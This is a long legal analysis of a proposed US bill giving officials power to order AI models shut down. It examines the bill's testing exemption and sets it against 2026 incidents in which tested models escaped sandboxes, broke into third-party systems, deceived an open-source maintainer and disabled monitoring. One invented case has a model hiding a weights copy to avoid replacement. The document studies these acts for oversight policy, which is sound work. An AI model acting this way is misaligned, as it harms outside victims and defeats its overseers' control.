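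A California order would also affect customers in every other state, so a company might argue that the state was interfering with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made such arguments harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the costs fell on farmers in other states.

### Whether a halt is a taking

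The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A shutdown order lets the company keep its weights, so the government has not taken the model in the ordinary sense. But since the 1920s, the Supreme Court has accepted that a regulation can go so far that it amounts to a taking.

Courts usually decide such cases with the factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They look at how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took. A company that trained a model after Congress had passed a shutdown law would struggle to argue that an order upset its expectations.

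Precedent on dangerous uses also helps the government. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court refused to compensate brewers whose buildings lost most of their value when the state banned alcohol. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), it held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because the land would recover its value when the ban ended.

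The Tahoe case suggests that a company would have its best claim to compensation if a shutdown were long. Land is still there after 32 months, but a frontier model may be nearly worthless by then because competitors will have released better ones. A two-week order would almost certainly require no compensation. An indefinite order based on a mistake would be harder to defend, which is another reason to give every order an end date.

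Even a successful claim would bring money later and would not switch the model back on. H.R. 9917 itself offers no compensation for a mistaken order, whereas the Court assumed that the owner of the poultry could sue for it. Congress could provide compensation when an order had no reasonable basis, though the prospect of owing billions of dollars might make officials hesitate in a real emergency.

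### Whether a model's output is speech

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute raised First Amendment concerns about a power to shut off AI systems, according to Reason. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and people use models to write, argue and look things up. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's output is itself protected. In May 2025, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Even if the output is not itself protected, users have a recognised right to receive information.

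The reason for an order would probably matter more than the nature of the output. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials sought to close an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem, since the closure targeted the prostitution and would have applied equally to any other shop used the same way. An order to stop an agent that was breaking into banks would be similar, because the government would be trying to prevent the break-ins, even if the agent used words and code to carry them out.

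An order to withdraw a model for giving dangerous answers is harder to defend because it is based on what the model says. If officials stopped a chatbot for explaining how to grow a virus, a court might treat the order as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which struck down a film censorship system, the Supreme Court required a censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Anthropic's draft would come close to that standard because the government would have to apply to a judge. Under H.R. 9917, the company would have to sue to challenge the order.

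National security could still justify an order that affected speech. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and accepted Congress's concern about the data the app collected. But Congress had passed that law after long debate, and the law gave the company months to comply. Courts might defer less to a single official acting overnight, especially if the order blocked a model's political answers along with its dangerous ones.

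### Political misuse

Thierer called a mandated kill switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Similar concerns arose in 2010, when members of Congress proposed emergency federal powers over the internet. They abandoned the effort, partly because critics feared that government control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure. H.R. 9917 is much narrower, since it applies to one company at a time and has the company operate the switch. But if millions of people rely on the same model for news and advice, an order to one company could still suppress a lot of speech.

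In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A federal judge in California found that the department's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was retaliation for the company's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. An appeals court upheld a separate designation that lets the department remove Anthropic's products from its systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

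Supporters of a shutdown power can fairly point out that the courts caught the retaliation. But Harris and Cho also found that the measures had made government contractors cautious, so a company can suffer before a judge rules in its favour, and even afterwards. Those measures mainly concerned what the government and its contractors bought, whereas a shutdown order could stop sales to everyone.

Proving retaliation might also be harder under H.R. 9917. The appeals court would normally look only at the government's file, and an official who wants to punish a company is unlikely to write that there. A trial court can order the government to hand over emails and officials to testify. The bill could let a company take a credible claim of political motive to a trial court while its main challenge continued in the D.C. Circuit.

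Lieu answers the general objection by saying that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) similarly summarised Rozenshtein's view of the June export controls as enormous power without a coherent legal framework. If officials can already take a model offline, a law with a trigger and a right of appeal could make abuse less likely. But H.R. 9917 weakens that argument because it leaves the export powers unchanged.

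Governor Newsom of California makes a different case for state power, arguing that leaving safety to the companies allows "the fox to guard the henhouse". Refusing to trust officials means trusting executives, who may lose billions of dollars by stopping a model. That is a good reason for some kind of government power, but it does not show that one cabinet secretary should be able to use it for months without a judge's approval.

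Officials could also use the power without issuing an order. A secretary who hinted at a shutdown might get a company to drop a customer or change how its model answered political questions. H.R. 9917 requires a report to Congress after an order but not after a threat, so people outside the department and the company might never know. Requiring officials to record every request to restrict a model, and to send the list to Congress, would offer protection for little extra work.

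### Mistakes and false confidence

Honest officials can also make mistakes. Klaassen and Frazier cited a poll, taken after the summer's incidents, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. After a frightening incident, a secretary could face strong pressure to stop a model before investigators knew which one was responsible. The sponsors' main protection against such mistakes is proportionality. An unsure official can order a company to limit one capability, which does less harm than a shutdown if the suspicion is wrong.

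A power to issue orders could add to the "false baseline of safety" that Thierer feared, because executives and customers may assume a model is safe if officials have not issued an order against it. H.R. 9917 does not require officials to test models routinely, so they might have issued no order only because they had not examined the model.

Supporters can reasonably reply that the bill requires the Secretary to revise the shutdown rules every year, so the initial minimum can change. They can also point to other pressures on companies, including lawsuits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, and a company could lose such a case even if it had met the federal minimum.

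Thierer's last objection concerns foreign competition. American law does not govern Chinese systems, and he compared the bill to the years of approvals that, in his view, held back American commercial drones while China came to dominate the market. The comparison better fits a licensing scheme, in which companies need permission for every product. Under H.R. 9917, a company can release a model without prior approval, and the Secretary can intervene only after a covered incident. The bill does not limit how often officials can issue orders or how long the orders can last, and the cost to American companies would depend mostly on those two factors.

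## What the law means by red-teaming and structured testing

An event counts as a covered incident under H.R. 9917 only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming but not structured testing. If a model broke into a stranger's computer during a test, its developer could reasonably conclude either that the bill required a report within 15 days or that it required nothing.

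### The wording of the exemption

The exemption appears in both the definition of a covered incident, where it applies to all four listed events, and the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which is one of those events. The repetition probably changes nothing, because the first definition already excludes a loss of control during a test. But Congress would have to amend both passages to make escapes from tests count as covered incidents.

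The exemption applies even to the clause on deaths and economic damage. If a company followed a written plan to test a grid-management agent at a working substation, and the agent caused a blackout that killed 12 hospital patients, then on a literal reading the deaths would not count under that clause.

H.R. 9917 defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses an adversarial method to find a system's limitations, risks, flaws and vulnerabilities. Engineers who copied a bank's network onto isolated machines and prompted a model to steal from it would meet all three conditions. Much of the wording resembles a definition in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025. The bill requires a controlled environment, while Biden's order said red-teaming was "often in a controlled environment".

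That requirement may have no effect. If red-teaming is structured testing that meets the three conditions, then "other structured testing" must fail at least one of them. A written chemistry exam for a model is a harmless example, since it is not adversarial and simulates nothing. But the test at the substation is also an example, because a working substation is not a controlled environment. Taken literally, the exemption covers every structured test, and the drafters could have left out the definition of red-teaming.

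The Secretary could not fix this by regulation, because the department's power to update definitions every year does not extend to "covered incident" or "red-teaming". The department could publish its own interpretation of structured testing, but judges would not have to accept it. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they decide for themselves what a federal statute means.

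### An exempt event needs no report

The exemption removes the company's reporting duty as well as the power to issue an emergency order, because both depend on the term "covered incident". The 15-day reporting period begins when a company becomes aware of a covered incident, so it never begins for an escape that falls under the exemption. The Secretary doesn't have to report to Congress either, since the bill requires that report only after an emergency order.

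The company must still be able to shut the model down, and the Secretary can subpoena documents to check whether an event was part of a test. But until a victim, a journalist or an employee told officials about the event, only the company would decide whether its test was structured.

A company that got this wrong and stayed silent for 100 days after the deadline could be fined $200 million, at $2 million a day, so a cautious company might report doubtful cases anyway. The threat is limited, though, because officials can fine a company only after they find out about the escape, and courts are reluctant to uphold a fine under a rule that gave no fair warning of what it required.

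### Two readings of "outside of"

The broad reading exempts everything a model does during a test, wherever the effects occur. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* took this view on the day Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, saying that an event identical to the Hugging Face break-in "wouldn't appear to trigger" the emergency power.

Ordinary English supports this, because a model that breaks into a server halfway through an evaluation has done so during the evaluation. The definition of red-teaming also includes looking for "unforeseen or undesirable behavior", and an escape is a clear example. It would be odd for a test to lose its exemption because the testers found what they were looking for. The drafters could also have copied a narrower exclusion that California had enacted ten months earlier.

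On the narrow reading, a test has limits, and whatever the model does to a third party's system occurs "outside of" them, because the owner never agreed to take part and the system was not in anyone's test plan. The word "occurrence" supports this reading, since one evaluation can contain several occurrences. If a model deceived its monitor inside the sandbox and then broke into a hospital's network, the deception could be exempt even though the break-in was not.

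The wording is hard to settle because "outside of" could refer to either the activity or the place. If a stray bullet from a shooting range breaks a window across the road, the bullet was fired during target practice, but the window is outside the range.

A lawyer could also defend the narrow reading by arguing that the red-teaming ended when the model got out, because the environment was no longer controlled. The undefined phrase "other structured testing" badly weakens this argument. Even if the evaluation is no longer red-teaming, it still has a plan, tasks and a scoring system, so the company can call it structured testing.

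A court might still accept the argument by reading "other structured testing" in light of the words around it, and limiting it to tests that are controlled and otherwise resemble red-teaming. Judges also dislike readings that make a definition useless. But in *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to narrow a phrase built in much the same way. It held that "any officer of customs or excise or any other law enforcement officer" included prison guards with no connection to customs. The Court relied partly on the repeated word "any", which H.R. 9917 does not use, so the case does not decide the question.

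"Controlled environment" is also undefined. It could mean that the company took proper precautions or that the precautions worked. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that European chemicals law uses a similar phrase. Official guidance on that law treats research as taking place under controlled conditions if there are measures to minimise or control people's exposure to the substance. By that standard, a well-built sandbox would still be a controlled environment after a model found an unknown hole in it. An American court would not have to follow that guidance, but this reading is a natural one, and it favours the company.

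The sponsors' purpose gives the narrow reading some support. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reported that they presented the bill as a response to the escape OpenAI disclosed and to future cases in which "deployed" models go rogue. But a model under test is not normally deployed, so the statement can support either side. The timing noted by Virtualization & Cloud Review further weakens the argument, since the drafters chose the bill's wording before anyone outside the companies knew of the break-in.

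If Congress passed the bill now, its members would know about the break-in when they voted, and a committee report could explain that an escape counts. Some judges would give that explanation weight, and others would ignore it.

The narrow reading better fits a law meant to protect the public, and the wording allows it, especially when the harm falls on someone who had nothing to do with the test. But the broad reading is close enough to the ordinary meaning that lawyers could in good faith advise a company to say nothing.

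### How other laws exclude tests

California's SB 53 has a much smaller exclusion. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve harm. But according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must also report a model that uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even without harm, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion covers only such deception, and only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

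The difference matters when a model does something the test was not designed to elicit. If a developer is measuring how well a model writes malicious code, and the model alters the monitoring log to hide what it has done, H.R. 9917 would exempt the tampering because it happened in a structured test. SB 53 would probably not, because the developer designed the evaluation to elicit malicious code, not deception. The developer might argue that it was testing for misbehaviour in general. SB 53 does not specify how closely the test must match the behaviour, though the words "this behavior" suggest that a general aim is not enough.

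SB 53 also makes no exception for testing when a loss of control injures someone. If a loss of control began in a carefully planned evaluation and hurt a patient, the developer would still have to report it.

New York copied California's exclusion almost word for word. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline to 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the governor has signed the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research. This exemption depends on who runs the test, so a university would not have to report a dangerous escape from its laboratory,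 but a company would have to report the same escape if it injured someone.

The FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, also limits its exclusion for tests to deception. Developers must report any loss of control, and any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if it happens during a test and nobody is hurt. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could still argue that a brief escape did not count.

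The European Union excludes testing from its whole AI Act, rather than from a list of incidents. Under *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, explains that the law should not undermine research. It adds that a company must comply once it puts the results on the market or into service.

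Article 2 also provides that "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check that the system complies with the Act. A hospital trying out a diagnostic system on real patients would fit this definition. The provision probably would not bring a model that had broken out of a sandbox to attack a bank back under the Act, because the model would not be serving its intended purpose and nobody would be using the attack to check compliance.

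The European exclusion has a fairly clear end point. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use, so Pistillo reads the exclusion as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. Pistillo accepts that whether the Act applies to internal use is still an open question. The definition of putting into service refers to own use "in the Union", which may leave out a model that a company uses only in California. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

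The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became law in July, amended other parts of Article 2 but left the testing exclusion unchanged. It also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and its introduction accepts red-teaming that assesses whether a system complies with the ban. This would not cover a company that generated such material for another reason and called the work red-teaming.

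| Law | What the test exclusion removes | Which tests qualify | A tested model breaks into a server, with no deception of its developer and no injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 (proposed) | All covered incidents | Red-teaming or other structured testing | Exempt on the broad reading, possibly reportable on the narrow one |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Deception of the developer | An evaluation designed to elicit it | Reportable if it is a loss of control |
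| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Deception of the developer | An evaluation designed to elicit it | Normally not reportable |
| EU AI Act | The whole Act | Research, testing and development before release or first use, except planned real-world trials | Outside the Act before release or first use |

### Four invented cases

In case A, a company wants to know whether its new model will lie to avoid being replaced. Engineers put the model on isolated machines, show it invented emails about its replacement and record what it does. The model copies a file it takes to be its own weights and hides the copy from the monitor, but nothing leaves the machines.

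This is red-teaming under H.R. 9917, and it is exempt under both readings. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would also exclude it, because the engineers designed the evaluation to elicit deception. But if the model hid a dangerous ability during the test and kept hiding it from the company's monitors after release, the concealment after release would be a covered incident.

In case B, a company tests a model's hacking ability in a sandbox with serious safeguards. The model finds an unknown flaw in the sandbox software, reaches the internet and breaks into a payroll firm's server to look for the answers to the test. The break-in is exempt on the broad reading, but on the narrow reading it happened outside the test, because the payroll firm's server was never part of the test.

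The narrow reading alone would not make the break-in a covered incident. If it caused no deaths and little damage, officials would have to show something like a loss-of-control scenario, which requires an unintended goal. Adam Thierer told Reason that the system in the July break-in "was directed to do something, and then did it". The company in case B could similarly argue that the model was pursuing its assigned goal of passing the test. Officials could answer that the company never intended the model to rob a payroll firm along the way. The officials' view seems better, but it depends on treating a step towards a goal as a goal in itself.

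If the model left a copy of itself running on the payroll firm's server, anything the copy did after staff ended the evaluation would be outside the test on either reading, which would weaken the company's position. The company might claim that the evaluation was still going on, and the bill has no rule for when an evaluation ends.

In case C, a contractor builds a simulated bank for a model to attack but mistakenly leaves the machines connected to the internet. A real bank happens to have the same web address as the invented one. The model follows its instructions and steals the real bank's customer records.

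The contractor in case C believed the environment was controlled, but it wasn't. If "controlled" refers to the actual environment rather than the contractor's belief, the exercise was not red-teaming. It was still structured testing, so the broad reading exempts it, and the careless company gets the same protection as the careful one in case B. The narrow reading would treat the theft as outside the test, because the plan did not include the bank's real computers.

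Even then, the theft might not count as a covered incident. The model was pursuing the goal its developer gave it and had hidden nothing, so the case hardly looks like a loss of control. The harm clause could apply because the developer did not intend an attack on a real bank, but only if the theft caused enough damage to meet that clause's threshold. The exemption is therefore only part of the problem in case C. The list of covered incidents also deals poorly with a model that obeys a mistaken instruction.

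In case D, a company gives an unreleased agent to 400 of its engineers, who use it for six months to repair software and manage servers. The company calls this a "pilot evaluation" and sends the engineers a short survey every month. In the fourth month, the agent switches off a monitoring tool because the tool is slowing its work.

Calling something a test should not be enough to exempt it, because a company could then call the first year of any model's use a pilot and avoid reporting for that year. A court would probably look at what the engineers were doing. A written question, a fixed end date and recorded results would suggest a test. It would suggest ordinary use if the repairs went into the company's products and the engineers would have had to do the same work without the agent. Case D looks much more like ordinary use, because a monthly survey adds very little structure.

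A better-organised pilot would be harder to classify. The company might record every error and compare the agent's work with that of engineers working without it, while still relying on the agent's repairs. The pilot would then be both a structured test and a deployment, and the broad reading would exempt whatever the agent did. SB 53 would avoid this difficulty because its exemption would not cover a pilot that nobody designed to elicit deception. The company would have to report the incident if the agent had used deception to get around the monitoring in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

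A company in case D could also argue that H.R. 9917 does not apply to its agent, because the agent had no outside users and the bill, as Broadband Breakfast described it, covers only systems offered to third parties. If a court agreed, the bill would not cover an unreleased model even when no test was under way.

### Whether training counts as testing

Training can look a lot like testing. Someone who saw only the practice tasks and scores in reinforcement learning might not be able to tell the training from an evaluation.

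Developers test a model to learn about it, whereas they train it to change it. H.R. 9917 defines red-teaming as a way to "identify" flaws, which fits testing but not training. The bill also exempts only testing, while the European exclusion covers "research, testing or development". If members of Congress had wanted to exempt training, they could have added a word such as "development".

European definitions draw the same distinction. They define training data as data used to fit a system's adjustable parameters, and testing data as data used to evaluate the system independently. The definition of a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for trying out new AI systems, lists developing, training, validating and testing as separate activities. Even so, Pistillo finds it unclear whether the European exclusion covers every stage of a model's development, from early experiments to the final rounds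 of training.

The better reading of H.R. 9917 is that training alone is not structured testing. If one of 10,000 copies of a model reached the internet while practising a task during training, the escape could be a covered incident, even if the company could argue that the testing exemption would cover the same escape during an evaluation.

Developers often mix training and testing. They pause training to evaluate the model and then resume, or they use the failures that red-teamers find in the next round of training. A company might have to report a model that escaped during training, but could claim the exemption if the model escaped an hour later, during a scheduled evaluation on the same machines. A company that scored every training task and kept the results could try to claim the exemption for the whole training run.

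## The test escapes of 2026 measured against the exemption

In 2026, AI models under test or in training at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute got into other people's computers, or tried to. Nobody died, and the disclosed damage was far below $100 million. H.R. 9917 could therefore cover these incidents only through its clauses on a system's behaviour, and only where the testing exemption did not apply.

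### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test without the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used by only a few staff and never meant for release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

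The models reached the internet on 8 July and searched for the test's answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says Hugging Face reported that the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July that the models also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

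Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI received a separate alert about its models' activity on its own research machines. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI made this public the next day, 13 days after the models first got online.

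The California Attorney General's Office, which is suing OpenAI on the state's behalf, alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's timeline, its own staff found the credentials and contacted Hugging Face. Either way, OpenAI made the connection with help from a victim that had a capable security team, which many victims would not have.

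OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July they discovered that models had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They shut the service down and fixed the weaknesses they had found. They restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and the models were on the internet a day later.

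OpenAI halted the active ExploitGym runs on 20 July but did not stop all training and inference on the research model until 25 July. On 29 July staff found and shut down another version from the same model family. Even a willing company cannot fully obey a shutdown order if it does not know where all copies of its models are running.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and included it in its September assessment.

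All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises, and Anthropic regularly runs them before releasing a model. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the models connected to the real internet.

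- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into the company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials, opened a database with several hundred rows of real data and deleted records.
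- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Once Anthropic began its review on 23 July, it moved quickly. It identified the first three incidents the next day, wrote to the victims on 27 July and published on 30 July. But the earliest of those three dated from April, and the two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic's first search missed it because the company overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic says its wider search afterward covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

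### Tests by the British government and other developers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had connected its models to the internet on purpose. It was comparing two simulated networks over 122 runs and wanted the models to have the tools a human attacker would have. In 10 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

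In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admitted that several cases came close to causing it.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour. It published its findings on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

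Meta and Google also confirmed similar break-ins, which CNN reported in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*) and The Indian Express in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Both cases involved tests, so they raise the same question about the exemption as the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

### Two cases outside formal tests

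The OpenAI research model that escaped on 20 September was in a training run, according to California's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK. The model reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed the escape within minutes, and staff had to stop the model by hand. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The accounts of this escape mention no harm to anyone.

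In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents were doing the company's work, so this was neither a test nor a training run. The case drew much less attention than the Hugging Face attack, but it fits H.R. 9917's list of covered incidents far better.

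### How the bill would classify them

| Incident | Exempt on the broad reading | Exempt on the narrow reading | Harm threshold met | Behavioural trigger met | Developer and model covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | Yes | No | No | Probably | Developer yes; GPT-5.6 Sol probably; research model doubtful |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No | Doubtful | Developer yes; model probably |
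| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and early Opus 4.6 | Yes | No | No | Probably not | Developer yes; models probably, though doubtful before release |
| Anthropic, research model | Yes | No | No | Probably not | Developer yes; model doubtful |
| AISI's tests | Yes | Probably not | No | Doubtful | Anthropic and OpenAI yes; AISI no |
| OpenAI, September training run | Probably not | No | No | Probably | Developer yes; model doubtful |
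| OpenAI, internal agents | No | No | No | Yes, if they used the ability | Developer yes; models doubtful if unreleased |

On the narrow reading, the exemption covers only the test itself, not strangers' servers. AISI's case is harder to place than the others because the test's design included the open internet. The design did not include the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive, so the narrow reading probably still excludes that attempt.

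The behavioural column depends mainly on whether a model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI would have trouble denying that this happened in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI had told the models to hack, but KQED pointed out that it had not told them to leave the test environment. The models also got around the limits on their network access, which resembles the bill's example of altering safety restrictions without permission.

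Anthropic has a better defence, because it could accept every fact in its assessment and still argue that no loss-of-control scenario had taken place. The assessment found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises they had been given. In some cases they tried to stop the task, and they made no attempt to hide what they did. The instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden text. The models also did not have to remove any restriction to get online, because the connection was already open.

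Mythos 5 comes closest to having pursued an unintended goal. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic surely did not intend it to attack 15 strangers' systems. But the model was still trying to capture the flag, so a court could find an unintended goal only by treating the reckless method as one.

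Even without the exemption, most of Anthropic's cases would fall outside the bill, because its list of covered incidents does not mention breaking into someone else's computer. The bill gives a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as an example of lost control, but has no similar example for access to a hospital's records or a company's database. The Secretary of Homeland Security would probably have had no power to respond when Opus 4.7 copied a real company's data and deleted some of its records.

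AISI's case shows a similar gap in the clause on concealment. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This was deception in the ordinary sense, but the clause applies only to hiding something from "a monitoring or shutdown mechanism", and a volunteer who reviews code for an open-source project is not one.

### Why an unreleased model is doubtful

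OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to their models and easily pass H.R. 9917's $500 million revenue threshold. But the revenue must come "from such technology". If "such" ties the bill's conditions to one particular model, a research model that nobody outside the company can use and that has earned nothing does not make its developer a covered entity.

Taken that far, the argument would exclude almost every model in the table. Opus 4.6 was still in testing in January 2026, and Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 came later, so none of them could have earned revenue in 2025. The law would not cover a new model until at least the January after its release. A court would probably avoid this result by treating a company's line of models as one technology, or by holding that a company that qualifies through one product has duties for all its large models.

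The bill's wording partly supports the second approach, because the shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity" and does not require that technology to be on sale. OpenAI described its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may well have passed the $100 million computing threshold, although similar size does not prove similar cost. But many of the bill's provisions are written for models with customers. For example, the company must be able to cut off users and must notify them of an order. These requirements make little sense for a prototype used by a handful of researchers.

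The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol would give officials a stronger basis for an order in the Hugging Face case. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production machine, and others copied rows from private datasets. But an order based on those acts might stop the wrong system. The commercial version of GPT-5.6 had safeguards that OpenAI had removed for the test, and shutting it down would have hurt customers while leaving the more dangerous model in the research network. The Secretary would need to write the order to cover the test configuration and the research model, and OpenAI could dispute whether the bill applied to either.

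### What nobody had to report or stop

Under the broad reading, OpenAI and Anthropic would not have had to send the Secretary a report on any of the break-ins during tests. This might have mattered little for the incidents that made headlines. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its models to the attack, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August, two weeks after the company went public. Anthropic also published its first three cases well within 15 days of finding them.

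A reporting duty matters more for incidents that a company does not choose to publish. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27 of these incidents by the time the state sued, according to IBTimes UK, so the public did not know about more than 50 others. The state learned the total only after it began investigating. The total is the company's own count, and not all of the incidents were successful attacks.

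The bill as written might have required an even earlier report, because the first signs of trouble came from training. On 8 May a model in training tried to get onto the internet after OpenAI had unintentionally given it a task it could not complete offline. By 26 May agents in the research environment had succeeded in getting online, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access around the same time. If these runs counted as training and not testing, and if the behaviour and the models qualified, OpenAI would have owed a report by about 10 June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. This depends on several conditions, but it suggests that a clear duty to report escapes could have given officials time to ask questions.

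H.R. 9917 also creates no duty to tell the victim. A company under an order must notify the operators and users of its model, who may be unaffected, but not the owner of a server the model has entered. Data-breach laws generally require the business that held people's information to notify them, but a business cannot report a theft it has not detected. Two of Anthropic's victims had detected nothing until Anthropic wrote to them. A report to the Secretary would not have helped them much, since it could arrive 15 days later and the bill does not require the department to warn victims.

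Finally, the bill sets no standards for a sandbox, does not require anyone to watch a test while it runs, and gives officials no power to delay a test. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that models had taken over part of its research network. Under the bill, OpenAI would not have had to tell any federal official about that decision or get federal approval for it. The same applies to training, since the bill does not mention it in the four shutdown abilities it requires.

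In August a group of state attorneys general tried to fill this gap with a letter. They demanded that OpenAI stop the testing that had led to the hack until it had met their conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Such a letter is not binding. On 21 August Alabama followed it with a subpoena, which can compel the company to produce documents but cannot stop a test.

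### Liability for harm done in a test

A testing exemption in H.R. 9917 would apply only to that statute. Other laws can still hold a developer responsible for what its model does to outsiders, though most of them apply after the damage is done and each has limits.

Computer-crime law is probably the weakest option, though it seems the most obvious. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff meant the models to hack targets inside a sandbox, and the published accounts contain no evidence that anyone meant them to enter Hugging Face's systems. A model cannot be a defendant, and a company normally commits a crime only through the people who work for it. Prosecutors would have a much better case if staff saw that a model had entered someone else's server and let it continue because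 they wanted to see the result.

The same act lets victims sue if their losses reach $5,000, but they too must prove an intentional breach. It also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. A developer could argue that a sandbox that let a model escape was badly designed software, and that the act therefore bars the claim.

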